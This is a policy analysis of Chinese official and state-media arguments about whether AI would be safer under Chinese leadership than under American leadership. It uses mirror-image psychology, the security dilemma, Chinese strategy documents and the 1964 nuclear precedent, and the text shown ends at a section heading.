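# Chinese arguments that AI would be safer under Chinese leadership

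## The Chinese claim and its American counterpart

The United States and China are the two leading builders of frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time. People in both countries expect these systems to change economies, armies and the balance of power between states. Many American officials, executives and researchers believe AI will be safer if the United States and its allies build the most advanced systems first. Chinese officials, state media and scholars often reply that American dominance is the danger, and that the remedy is either Chinese leadership or a world in which nobody dominates. In these exchanges, "safer" can mean protection from war and coercion, from criminals who misuse a model, or from loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways people cannot stop. Speakers on both sides shift between these meanings.

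### The democratic-lead argument

The democratic-lead argument holds that AI will be safer if democracies, led by the United States, stay ahead of China. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, sets it out in full in *2028* (2026), a policy paper that imagines one future with a commanding democratic lead and one without. *2028* starts from the premise that the political systems where the most advanced AI first appears will shape the rules and norms for everyone else. The Chinese Communist Party already uses AI to censor speech and watch ethnic minorities in Xinjiang. Powerful AI would strengthen the Chinese military and free the Party from relying on human enforcers, a reliance that has so far limited what any authoritarian government can do. A close race would also push companies in both countries to release models without prudent testing, and would make governments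 reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic therefore wants a lead of 12 to 24 months, and adds that talks with China about AI safety are most likely to succeed when the American advantage is large.

American officials tend to be blunter and say less about safety. In clips that open the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that the country wants to keep its lead, and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that it cannot lose "the AI arms race". The host, Ryan Hass, says that the Trump administration often uses the race to explain its drive for more energy and for limits on the regulation of AI companies. This is in tension with Anthropic's reasoning that a lead is useful partly because it leaves room for caution. A government can want to win without wanting to be careful, so this report looks for a Chinese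 counterpart only to the argument that a country's lead would make AI safer.

### Four versions of the Chinese claim

No single Chinese argument turns the American one round. There are at least four claims to keep apart, and a person can accept one of them while rejecting another:

Version 1: American dominance of AI is dangerous.

Version 2: No single country should dominate AI.

Version 3: Chinese leadership makes AI safer, or the world more stable.

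Version 4: China must get ahead first, for safety's sake.

Version 1 is a complaint about American power. Washington has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the capabilities of American models. China answered that the United States was trying to suppress Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press story. A charge of monopoly may be purely commercial, but it becomes version 1 when the speaker adds that the monopoly harms others.

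Such complaints draw on an older vocabulary, whose central word is hegemony (霸权, *baquan*). English-speaking political scientists often use "hegemony" neutrally, for the position of the strongest state. In Chinese political language it means the domination of others by a stronger power, and it is always a term of blame. A 2023 commentary in China Daily, a state-run English-language newspaper, describes war as the core of an American policy of re-establishing world hegemony "in the guise of freedom and liberty". The commentary is not about AI, but a reader who knows the word's history will recognise the same accusation in a text about chips or models. That history also makes it nearly impossible for a Chinese official to recommend Chinese hegemony by that name, so anyone who believes in version 3 will have to call it leadership or responsibility.

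Version 2 objects to the contest itself. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, Chen (2026) reported for the *Global Times*, a state-run tabloid, that Chinese experts wanted the major AI powers to share responsibility for the technology and to stop treating progress as winner-takes-all. The article argues that the shared risks of AI would remain even if one country won. That reasoning counts against a Chinese winner as much as an American one. But Anthropic estimates that American frontier systems are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, and a country that is behind gives up little by asking that nobody lead. Americans likewise give up little by arguing for a democratic lead while they are ahead. Only if China took the lead would it become clear how many Chinese supporters of version 2 are sincere.

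Version 3 requires the speaker to hold that AI, or the world around it, would be safer under Chinese leadership than under American leadership. The speaker should also name some feature of China that would make it so. Pride in Chinese engineering does not meet this standard, and neither does praise for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if it is only for being cheap or affordable for poorer countries.

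Version 4 turns the comparison into a plan, and it requires the most assumptions. Its supporters must hold a view of the two countries and also believe that there is a decisive lead to win and that safety depends on who wins it. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, an American think tank, gives a reason to expect few supporters in China. He says on the podcast that the American laboratories are fixed on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any cognitive task a person can, while China's overriding aim is to put AI to work in factories, hospitals, schools and government services. His colleague R. David Edelman says on the same programme that the idea of a race is more "baked into the dynamic" in China than in the United States, where it more often serves to justify policies after the fact. The two remarks are compatible if China is racing mainly for growth and self-reliance,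 but that would not be version 4, in which the reason for racing is safety.

Only versions 3 and 4 mirror the democratic-lead argument that the rival's lead is dangerous and one's own lead is the remedy. Version 1 matches the first part and leaves the second open, while version 2 denies that anyone's lead is the remedy. Version 3 includes both parts, and version 4 adds the urgency that runs through Anthropic's paper. So even a large number of Chinese texts condemning American monopoly would not establish that anyone in China sees a Chinese lead as the remedy.

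### What Bronfenbrenner heard

Urie Bronfenbrenner, a psychologist at Cornell University, gave the idea of a mirror image in superpower politics its name in his 1961 essay "The Mirror Image in Soviet-American Relations". He grew up in the United States with Russian spoken at home, which, he told Glen Elder in the interview *Urie Bronfenbrenner*, forced him always to see things from another point of view as well. He first visited the Soviet Union in 1960 (Time magazine later counted nine visits) and talked with ordinary people in Russian, without an interpreter.

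Soviet citizens told him that the United States was the aggressor, that its government exploited and deceived its people, and that most Americans did not really support it. They thought that nobody could trust American promises and that American policy verged on madness. Americans believed the same things about the Soviet Union. In a mirror image like this one, two rivals each see themselves as peaceful and the other as the threat.

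Bronfenbrenner gave a smaller example from an American classroom, which Residua's *Young Trees* (1983) repeats from a 1963 magazine article. A child asked why the Russians had trees along a road. One classmate guessed that the trees hid what was going on beyond it, and another that planting them made work for prisoners. Asked about trees along American roads, the children mentioned shade and dust. They didn't dispute the facts, but they assumed a worse motive when Russians had planted the trees.

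The 1961 essay is only suggestive evidence. Bronfenbrenner heard from people who were willing to talk to a foreigner in a police state, not from a random sample of Soviet citizens, and he had no matching interviews with Americans for comparison. He may also have been a sympathetic listener, since Time reported that he found Soviet child-rearing more efficient than the American kind at achieving its goals.

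State control of information also explains much of what his speakers believed about America, though that doesn't mean they were pretending to believe it. A report in the records of the U.S. State Department describes the questions that Soviet visitors asked at an American exhibition in six cities, and concludes that their picture of America came mainly from the Soviet mass media and from foreign sources that the Soviet government had selected. Many visitors doubted that picture but were still influenced by it because they had few other sources. An American guide recalled, in an account for the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, that skilled propagandists at such exhibitions stood among the listeners and interrupted to ask why America lynched Black people and surrounded the Soviet Union with military bases. The guide also recalled that the bravest visitors told the propagandists to shut up,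 and that women who had lost relatives in the Second World War spoke of the need for peace.

Bronfenbrenner studied citizens who had no control over missiles. *The Prevention of World War III* (Deutsch, 1983), an essay by the American psychologist Morton Deutsch, cites a comparison of hard-line thinkers closer to power in the United States and the Soviet Union. Richard Pipes and Robert Conquest on the American side held views similar to those of the Soviet leaders Mikhail Suslov and Grigory Romanov. Both groups saw the other side's leadership as a single bloc that negotiation could not change.

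Intelligence analysts use a similar phrase, to "mirror-image" a rival, for the nearly opposite mistake of assuming that he thinks as you do. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) gives the example of American estimators in the 1950s, who projected their own preferences and technical abilities onto the Soviet Union and so overestimated its future nuclear forces. An American who takes for granted that China wants a lead in AI for the reasons Anthropic gives is assuming version 4 without having found an example of it.

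### Self-exception and the security dilemma

A mirror image does not prove that either side is wrong. Deutsch thought that each superpower was right to believe the other hostile and dangerous to peace, but wrong in how it judged itself. He wrote that research had shown that American students rated an action by the United States toward the Soviet Union more favourably than the same action by the Soviet Union toward the United States. This is a small case of self-exception, or judging one's own power safe by a standard one does not apply to a rival.

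Self-exception is easier to allege than to establish, because two countries may actually differ. Someone who thinks power is dangerous when no court, press or election can check it can apply that standard consistently and still judge two countries differently, if one has more of these checks. Anthropic's paper claims to reason this way, since it locates the danger in "any powerful authoritarian political systems" with access to frontier AI, not in China as such. A Chinese writer could likewise propose a general standard, such as a country's record of foreign wars, and find that the United States fails it. Speakers make an exception for their own side when they drop a standard once it counts against them.

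Two governments that judged themselves fairly could still frighten each other. In a security dilemma, a term the scholar John Herz coined in 1950, steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Deutsch's example dates from the same period. The United States decided to develop and test the hydrogen bomb to keep its military superiority, when it might have worked for an agreement to ban such tests. The Soviet Union then tried to catch up, and soon both were stockpiling the weapon. American leaders believed that the Soviets would have tested the bomb and looked for advantage in it if they had been first. "They were probably right," Deutsch comments. A security dilemma can therefore arise even when neither side misreads the other, although misreading makes it worse.

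A given rivalry may not be a trap of this sort. Some theorists saw the Cold War as a spiral of mutual fear, while others trusted deterrence. The political scientist Robert Jervis traced their disagreement to different views of Soviet intentions, not to differences in values or method. Restraint may calm a rival that is mainly afraid, but it may help one that wants to dominate. Arguments about AI run into the same difficulty, so it matters a great deal what the people making the Chinese claim actually believe.

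### How to read Chinese sources

Chinese texts on AI differ widely in authority. The most authoritative are speeches by Xi Jinping, who leads both the party and the state, and formal plans from the party leadership and the State Council, China's cabinet. Officials further down have to act on these. The ministries come next. A Ministry of Foreign Affairs spokesperson gives the government's position, but often in a few guarded sentences in answer to a journalist's question. Below the ministries are the main party and state media, above all the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the party's Central Committee, and the news agency Xinhua. The *Global Times* belongs to the *People's Daily* but is a tabloid with more freedom to be rude. Individual scholars come last because they speak in their own names. A retired official is harder to rank. Cui Tiankai, for example, a former ambassador to Washington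 who called in September 2026 for more dialogue on AI, is well connected but can no longer make commitments on the government's behalf.

The tone of Chinese statements varies with the rank of the source. When Anthropic's chief executive argued that same month for slowing both AI development and China's progress, the foreign ministry deplored "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", while the *Global Times* wrote of a "Cold War playbook". Quoting the *Global Times* as what "China says" would overstate the official position.

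Rank measures authority, and authority is not the same as candour. Anthropic observes that the main Chinese voices calling American controls on chip exports futile are officials and state media, who are probably trying to influence policymakers in Washington, whereas executives at leading Chinese AI companies say that the shortage of chips is holding them back. On that account the lower-ranking speakers are the better witnesses. (Anthropic has interests of its own in the matter, since it competes with those companies and favours tighter controls.)

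The intended reader also matters. *China Daily* and the English edition of the *Global Times* address foreigners, so a claim that appears only there may be only a message to Washington or to governments that have not chosen a side. The same claim in a Chinese-language text for party officials is better evidence that the leadership wants its own people to act on it. But domestic texts are slanted too, because an external enemy is useful at home. Deutsch noted that the Soviet establishment used the struggle against imperialism to justify autocracy, while the American establishment used the struggle against communism to justify secrecy and intervention abroad.

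Because of censorship, no scholar in China can safely publish the view that AI under the Communist Party would be a menace to the world, so the scarcity of such articles is weak evidence of what scholars think. Disagreements within the range that censors permit are more informative, such as those between a writer who wants China to lead and one who wants nobody to lead. So are admissions that are inconvenient for both the writer and the state. Western readers faced the same problem with Soviet scholarship on America, and disagreed about whether it was propaganda or honest perception. Morton Schwartz (1980) thought the question worth pursuing because so much of Soviet conduct depended on how the Kremlin expected the United States to behave.

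Public statements are therefore imperfect evidence of what either side believes. Edelman judges that both countries use the idea of an AI race to serve other ends. But people can come to believe an argument they first used for other purposes. Deutsch describes how a government that has spent heavily because of a belief comes under pressure to stop doubting it. His example is the American decision to build the MX missile, which strengthened commitment to the view of Soviet intentions on which it was based. Similarly, an official who has spent years defending a costly AI programme as protection against American hegemony may well come to believe that argument.

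Readers also bring their own biases to these texts. Jervis found overwhelming support in psychology and history for the hypothesis that decision-makers fit incoming information into the theories and images they already hold. An American convinced that China seeks domination can dismiss version 2 as propaganda and accept version 4 as a confession, even though both may come from writers of the same rank under the same censors.

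## Official statements and strategy documents

The obvious source for version 1, the complaint that American dominance is dangerous, is a foreign ministry report from February 2023, published in English as China Daily's *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023). The Chinese title is harsher. In a bilingual copy, Kekenet's *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023), "hegemony" translates three Chinese words that all begin with the character 霸 and mean roughly hegemony, high-handedness and bullying. The report has a chapter each on politics, the military, the economy, technology and culture.

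The chapter on technology mentions AI only once, in a list of fields in which the United States has imposed controls. ChatGPT was less than three months old at the time, and most of the chapter concerns older disputes. The ministry complains, for instance, that a semiconductor agreement the United States imposed in the 1980s helped cut Japanese firms' market share from 50 percent to 10 percent. It comes closest to the subject of safety when it accuses the United States of using technology it already controls to hack and eavesdrop on "rivals or allies", but it does not extend that charge to AI.

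In one passage, the ministry anticipates the democratic-lead argument. It says Washington puts "democracy" and "human rights" labels on technology to excuse a blockade of other countries, and forms alliances on chips and 5G networks to keep its monopoly. An official who accepts this would see the talk of democracy as a pretext and have little reason to ask whether democracies would handle powerful AI better. But the charge is about American motives, and even if it is true, Anthropic could still be right that AI is more dangerous in the hands of a government that no court or newspaper can check.

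BNN Bloomberg's *China Blasts US for Military, Cultural Hegemony as Ties Sour* quotes the ministry's closing demand that the United States examine its conduct and "quit its hegemonic, domineering and bullying practices". The ministry does not propose that anyone follow Beijing instead, so the report supports only version 1.

### Equal rights and no monopolies

Xi Jinping announced China's main statement of principles on AI, the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), in October 2023, a day after the US government tightened its controls on chip exports. The text doesn't name the United States, but China is clearly referring to it when it opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". China bases this objection on the principle that all states have an equal right to AI, regardless of their size, power or "social system". This is version 2,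 the view that no single country should dominate.

The phrase "social system" contradicts the premise of the democratic-lead argument, which is that a country's form of government affects whether it should have advanced AI. An official who says political systems are irrelevant to that question also could not easily argue version 3, that AI is safer in Chinese hands because of China's political system.

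On this view, countries should be judged by their conduct. In the Initiative, China opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs, asks all countries and "especially major countries" to be prudent with military AI, and calls for AI to always remain under human control. Anyone can apply these standards to China too. For example, the surveillance of minorities in Xinjiang would be a fair test of the Initiative's clause against ethnic discrimination in data collection and product development.

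A longer and milder text, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf, 2025), followed in July 2025. The full version has thirteen points and contains neither "hegemony" nor "monopoly". The tenth point, on safety, covers risk assessment, shared information about threats, and research to make AI systems easier to interpret. Elsewhere the plan lists tasks for "leading countries in AI", such as joint laboratories with developing countries and platforms on which states would recognise each other's safety assessments. Beijing thus accepts that more than one country is ahead, presumably including China, and gives those countries duties. This is a weak form of version 2, since the plan objects to exclusion but says almost nothing against leading.

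Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning was blunter in June 2026, when a journalist asked her about the global AI race. Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries, still less dominated by contest* (2026) reports her answer that AI should not be owned by major countries, much less dominated by contest and rivalry. This is the plainest official statement of version 2. Read literally, it rules out Chinese ownership too, because China calls itself a major country. But as evidence of good faith, Mao listed only things China had proposed or hosted.

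Xi made similar points the next month at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He objected to "placing one country's security over that of others", which is close to describing how a security dilemma starts. He also called China a responsible major country, the official term for a power that uses its strength for the common good, and said that it had always been committed to providing "international public goods" in AI.

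With that phrase, Xi came closer than anyone quoted so far to version 3, the claim that Chinese leadership makes AI safer. He said that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security" and is improving its laws and ethical rules, which could support that claim. But he did not compare China with the United States or ask other countries to accept China's lead, so he did not make the full argument.

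It is unclear what risks Xi has in mind when he talks about AI safety. In his speech at the World AI Conference, he called for measures "to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, writes in DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that this was his first known mention of such a risk in connection with AI. She is not sure that he means what Western researchers mean. "Controllability" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity, or a preference for domestic technology. An essay published the day before the speech in the party's main theory journal seemed to her to use human control even more broadly, to mean preserving human judgment and power. Xi also distinguished between "inherent and secondary risks", and Arcesati thinks "inherent" may indicate concern about flaws in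 the models themselves.

### The organisation in Shanghai

China has also tried to turn version 2 into an institution. At the 2025 conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation and spoke of offering "more Chinese solutions", according to Zhang and Chen's *China issues action plan for global AI governance* (2025) in the *Global Times*. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body, headquartered in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam sent representatives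 to sign on 31 July, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

Xi told the conference that WAICO had "come into being", but the organisation has not yet been set up. In November 2026 China's legislature ratified the agreement to establish it. The foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun then said that China was the first country to ratify, that there were 38 founding members, and that preparations to set up the organisation were continuing (Yicai, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026, in Chinese). He said that WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and on building up the abilities of developing countries. This would help address unequal access to AI, but it would do much less about war, misuse or loss of control unless the members later give WAICO some role in testing or restraining the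 most capable models.

Version 2 also has supporters outside China. At the conference, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres does not write under Chinese censorship, and whether he is right does not depend on whether Chinese officials agree with him. The same report quotes Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thanking China for its "leadership" in founding WAICO, so at least one member is happy for China to convene a system of shared governance.

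Kendra Schaefer, who directs technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, is less trusting. In the DigiChina forum, she calls WAICO a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance and a way of pushing developing countries towards Chinese AI systems. She thinks it may appeal to governments that cannot afford the best American models and do not want to take rules from institutions they had no part in building. She adds that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance bodies have not been very successful, and she wants to see a broader range of countries join before she takes this one seriously. If Schaefer is right, WAICO would give China a leadership position under the name of version 2, though members would also benefit and none has been forced to sign.

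The ethics action plan of July 2026, which China's industry ministry helped guide, belongs to the same diplomatic effort. The official summary, Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), describes countries acting "in light of their national conditions" on matters such as sorting AI risks into tiers. It also promotes the open release of tools that explain a model's decisions, protect privacy or reduce bias. The summary does not call any country too powerful or say that any country should lead, so it does not support versions 1, 3 or 4. It fits version 2 only in assuming that every government will set its own rules. The same is roughly true of a companion plan from the state planning commission and other departments, which covers eight areas from data to ethics, according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026).

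### Military AI and the talks in Shenzhen

Chinese officials criticise American AI most sharply over its use in war. In March 2026 a journalist asked China's defence ministry about reports that the US Department of War had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, and that American forces had used AI extensively in operations against Venezuela and Iran. The spokesperson, Jiang Bin, replied that such uses of AI eroded restraint and accountability in war and risked "technological runaway". Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that he opposed using a lead in AI "to pursue absolute military dominance". Dawn's *China sounds alarm over US military use of AI* also quotes him as saying that the dystopia of the American film *The Terminator* "could one day come true".

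This is version 1 with a real claim about safety. Jiang connected two dangers that the 2023 report on hegemony had not connected or had ignored: the United States using AI to violate other countries' sovereignty, and AI escaping human control because soldiers have delegated too much to it. His current example was the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which, Dawn notes, broke out days before the American strike on Iran. The dispute set the company that makes the fullest argument for a democratic lead in AI against the military of the democracy it wants in the lead.

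Jiang's wording is narrower than it first appears. It allows a country to hold a lead if it doesn't use it for domination, and to have AI weapons if humans control them. He needed both qualifications because the Five-Year Plan, which the legislature adopted at a session that closed a day later, moves the Chinese military towards what it calls "intelligentised" warfare, with an emphasis on AI and on unmanned and autonomous systems, according to the defence publisher Janes. A Chinese officer can support both the plan and the statement without contradicting himself, though an American officer reading both will probably notice only the plan.

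A week earlier, a Chinese television reporter asked the foreign ministry about talks between the Department of War and AI companies on tools that would search China's power grids and other networks for weaknesses. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), the reporter cited someone familiar with the Pentagon's thinking, who called the work a response to what was coming out of China and to a lack of guardrails there. Mao Ning answered that the United States had long been "the leading source of instability in cyberspace". Each government described its own activity as a reaction and the other's as the cause, as in Bronfenbrenner's mirror image, though one of them may have been right.

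China's tone was much calmer at the summits later in the year. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards on AI at the White House in September, while President Trump resisted curbs. The two met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, alongside others on trade, drugs, fraud and Taiwan. In it, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a more definite claim from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account does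 not mention this agreement. Bessent may have overstated what he heard, or Beijing may have preferred not to put a military commitment in writing.

None of the four versions appears in China's sentence about AI, but the summits do offer material for version 3. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts the two leaders in its headline, and a Chinese official could have used that contrast to argue that AI would be safer under the power that accepts regulation than under the power that refuses it. Xinhua's account of the talks does not include that argument. It describes a relationship of "strategic stability", a phrase from nuclear diplomacy for a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, which suggests two equals managing a danger together. That fits poorly with Mao Ning's statement that major countries should not own AI,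 although two governments can agree to be careful without claiming to own it.

### What Chinese leaders tell their own officials

The documents that direct officials inside China focus instead on how the country can catch up in AI and then lead. The State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017 opens with the aim of building a first-mover advantage. By 2020 China was to keep pace with the advanced countries, by 2025 to achieve major breakthroughs, with some of its technology leading the world, and by 2030 to reach a world-leading level overall and become the world's "primary" centre of AI innovation, in the usual English translation. The Chinese adjective, 主要, can also mean "major", and Chinese has no articles, so "a major centre" is a possible reading. That reading would make China one leader among several, though a "world-leading level overall" would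 still put it at or near the top.

The plan justifies this effort by describing AI as a new focus of international competition and a new engine of growth, which developed countries already treat as a way to strengthen themselves. It concludes that China must take the initiative to gain an economic advantage and protect its national security. The State Council also expected AI to benefit China by helping the authorities detect changes in the public mood and by playing an irreplaceable part in maintaining social stability, a use of the technology that Anthropic fears.

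In the plan, the State Council also warned that AI might disrupt employment, invade privacy and challenge law and ethics, and it called for an initial system for assessing and controlling AI risks by 2025. But these are precautions to take while developing AI. The plan never argues that AI will be safer for the world if China develops it first, which version 4 would require.

Xi's remarks to the Politburo, the party's top policymaking group of about two dozen people, follow the same order of priorities. Arcesati points out in the DigiChina forum that outsiders see only official summaries of the Politburo's study sessions. At the October 2018 session, Xi called AI a strategic technology and said faster development would help China win the initiative in global technological competition. He said key technologies must be firmly in China's own hands. He also told officials to study the risks and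 keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.

In April 2025, with American chip controls in place, Xi Jinping told the Politburo to face up to the gaps between China and the leaders in AI, to rely on China's own strength, and to direct AI towards practical applications. He wanted systems for monitoring the technology, warning of risks and responding to emergencies. He also said that AI could be an international public good and that China should help developing countries to acquire it. He was addressing a domestic audience, so this cooperative language is not meant only for foreigners. But in the summary of his remarks, he does not give the world's safety as the reason for closing the gaps.

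The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) means both "safety" and "security". When a Chinese plan calls for AI development to guarantee national *anquan*, it means protecting the Chinese state and society from enemies, disorder and dependence on foreign suppliers. Translating the word as "safety" could make such a passage read, wrongly, as version 4. The nearest American counterpart is the view of officials like Doug Burgum that the United States must not lose an arms race. These texts contain no equivalent of Anthropic's argument that a lead would leave time for caution.

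The current Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) pledges "extraordinary measures" in China's bid for global leadership in AI, quantum technology and other fields, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). Researchers in that article remark on the plan's confidence, and one says that in the previous plan Chinese policymakers had mainly been anxious not to fall too far behind the United States. Caixin's commentary *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) finds the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", given that Chinese developers had made seven of the 28 highest-ranked language models at the time. The two impressions are compatible if Beijing is confident about technology in general but regards AI mainly as equipment for its factories and hospitals, which is how Kyle Chan of Brookings describes its aims for AI.

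Version 1 also appears in the plan. In the Chinese text printed by Northnews (2026), a survey of the international situation warns that the threat of hegemonism and power politics is rising. The previous plan, from 2021, had a similar warning. The leadership therefore makes the complaint about hegemony to the officials who must carry out its orders, as well as to foreigners. But the warning is about world politics in general, and the same survey treats the new technological revolution as an opportunity for China. The plan does not combine the two into an argument that Chinese AI would protect the world from America.

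Version 4 may sound too much like a bid for hegemony for any official to write, even if the leadership believed it. That would explain its absence from Xi's Shanghai speech well, but its absence from the domestic texts less well, because they openly state that China should lead the world in AI by 2030. There was no obvious reason to state that goal and omit a flattering justification, though officials may have thought the justification unnecessary. The Politburo summaries also leave out most of what people said in the meetings.

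When official texts do connect safety with leadership, they tend to reverse Anthropic's reasoning, which is that a lead would allow developers to be careful. Xi wants care so that development can continue, and in Shanghai he compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, also writing in the DigiChina forum, says Chinese decision-makers gave the safety of the underlying models a low priority while those models lagged. Now that Chinese models are near the frontier, she says, Beijing recognises that "credible global leadership requires engaging with shared international concerns". On her account, safety helps China to lead, though she leaves open whether Beijing will act on what it says.

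### Rejecting hegemony while seeking to lead

In June 2026 Mao Ning said that major countries should not own AI. Three months earlier, China's legislature had adopted a plan to become a global leader in it. There is little evidence that Mao's statement was a deliberate attempt to deceive foreigners about this ambition. The State Council published its 2030 goal openly in 2017. Xinhua's report on the founding of WAICO calls China "a global leader in AI development" and also includes Guterres's appeal for every nation to have a seat at the table. Arcesati notes that Xi addressed the nation and the world at once in his Shanghai speech. The texts differ mostly in emphasis, with more about sharing in those meant for foreigners and more about competition in those meant for officials.

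The Chinese government answers the charge of contradiction by distinguishing leadership, which means being good at something, from hegemony, which means using strength to coerce others. Xi told the party congress in 2022 that China would never seek hegemony or expansion, whatever stage of development it reached. Deng Xiaoping went further at the United Nations in 1974, saying that if China ever became a superpower that bullied and exploited other countries, the people of the world should expose it, oppose it and help the Chinese people overthrow it. On this view, China can consistently try to build the best AI in the world while demanding that nobody use AI to dominate. In his statement on military AI, Jiang Bin objected to the misuse of a lead, which fits the same distinction.

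The reply is coherent, but it implies that an American lead is also harmless until somebody misuses it. Version 1 therefore has to rest on American conduct rather than on the size of American companies or the quality of their models. Chinese officials do cite conduct, including the sanctions on Huawei, the chip controls, the surveillance of allies and the use of AI in strikes on Iran. They then have to accept the same standard for China, whose own draft controls on AI exports, published in October 2026, appear to conflict with the Initiative's complaint about obstructing other countries.

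Official texts do not always pass this test. Both the 2023 report on hegemony and Xi's Shanghai speech object to "overstretching" the idea of national security. Yet Xi's own doctrine of "holistic" national security, introduced in 2014, is very broad, covering politics, the economy, culture and technology, among other things. Beijing thus condemns as a pretext in Washington the kind of broad definition it endorses at home. An official could answer that China's doctrine protects China, while American controls apply to factories in other countries. That difference matters to a Dutch or Japanese maker of chip equipment, but less to a foreign company that has to satisfy Chinese security rules.

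Promises about China's intentions also don't cover power it might gain unintentionally. If developing countries build their hospitals and ministries on Chinese models, they will depend on China whether or not Beijing wanted to dominate them. Schaefer sees the popularity of open Chinese models as an exceptional opportunity to cultivate such dependency. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, doubts that China would put its promises of diversity and equality above its political preferences. Her example is Taiwan, which is training a language model on its own government data, minority languages and traditional characters to reduce its dependence on Chinese models. Xi praised this sort of cultural independence in Shanghai, but Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort.

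### The bomb that was to break a monopoly

On 16 October 1964 China tested its first nuclear weapon. In a statement the same day, its government said that American nuclear blackmail had forced China to develop the bomb in its own defence. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests the year before, and the Chinese government called it a fraud meant to preserve their nuclear monopoly. It said China's aim was to break that monopoly and eventually eliminate nuclear weapons. It promised never to be the first to use them, under any circumstances, and proposed a summit of all the world's countries to discuss a complete ban.

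The statement on the Chinese bomb already contains most of the present argument about AI. In it, China argued that a few powers held a dangerous technology and made rules to keep others from getting it, that China was compelled to acquire it, and that the world would be safer as a result because China would be restrained and the monopoly would end. China even called its bomb a contribution to world peace. This is close to version 3, except that China claimed only a share of nuclear power, not leadership. It is not version 4, because a second party can end a monopoly by having the weapon, without being ahead.

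The precedent therefore suggests a position that the four versions do not quite capture, that China must be strong in AI so that nobody can dominate. An official with this view could sincerely support both Mao Ning's statement and the 2030 goal. Neither the Initiative nor Xi's Shanghai speech mentions 1964, so it would be wrong to say that Chinese AI policy follows the 1964 statement. But the statement shows that a Chinese government has used this reasoning before, about nuclear weapons, and that the reasoning need not lead to a demand for supremacy.

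It also shows how little such reasoning reassures a rival. Officials in the Kennedy administration had discussed destroying China's nuclear sites before the test, and a Chinese description of the bomb as an instrument of peace was unlikely to change American minds. The pledge not to use nuclear weapons first was at least specific, and a rival could judge whether the way China stored and deployed its warheads was consistent with it. The nearest equivalents in the AI texts are commitments to human control and the common good, and it is much harder to say what would breach either.

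The comparison with the bomb is also weak because a single successful test gave China the weapon in 1964, whereas no similar event would show Chinese officials that an American monopoly on AI was over. The best models change every few months, and a country that has caught up can fall behind again. The argument for breaking a monopoly could then justify first catching up and later moving ahead as a margin of safety, without anyone in Beijing having decided that China should dominate.

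## State media and commentators

Chinese officials seldom compare China directly with the United States when they speak about AI safety. Journalists and commentators do so more readily, perhaps because they don't have to negotiate with American officials. A few come close to version 3, the claim that Chinese leadership makes AI safer, but most only attack the United States.

### The superhero and the supervillain

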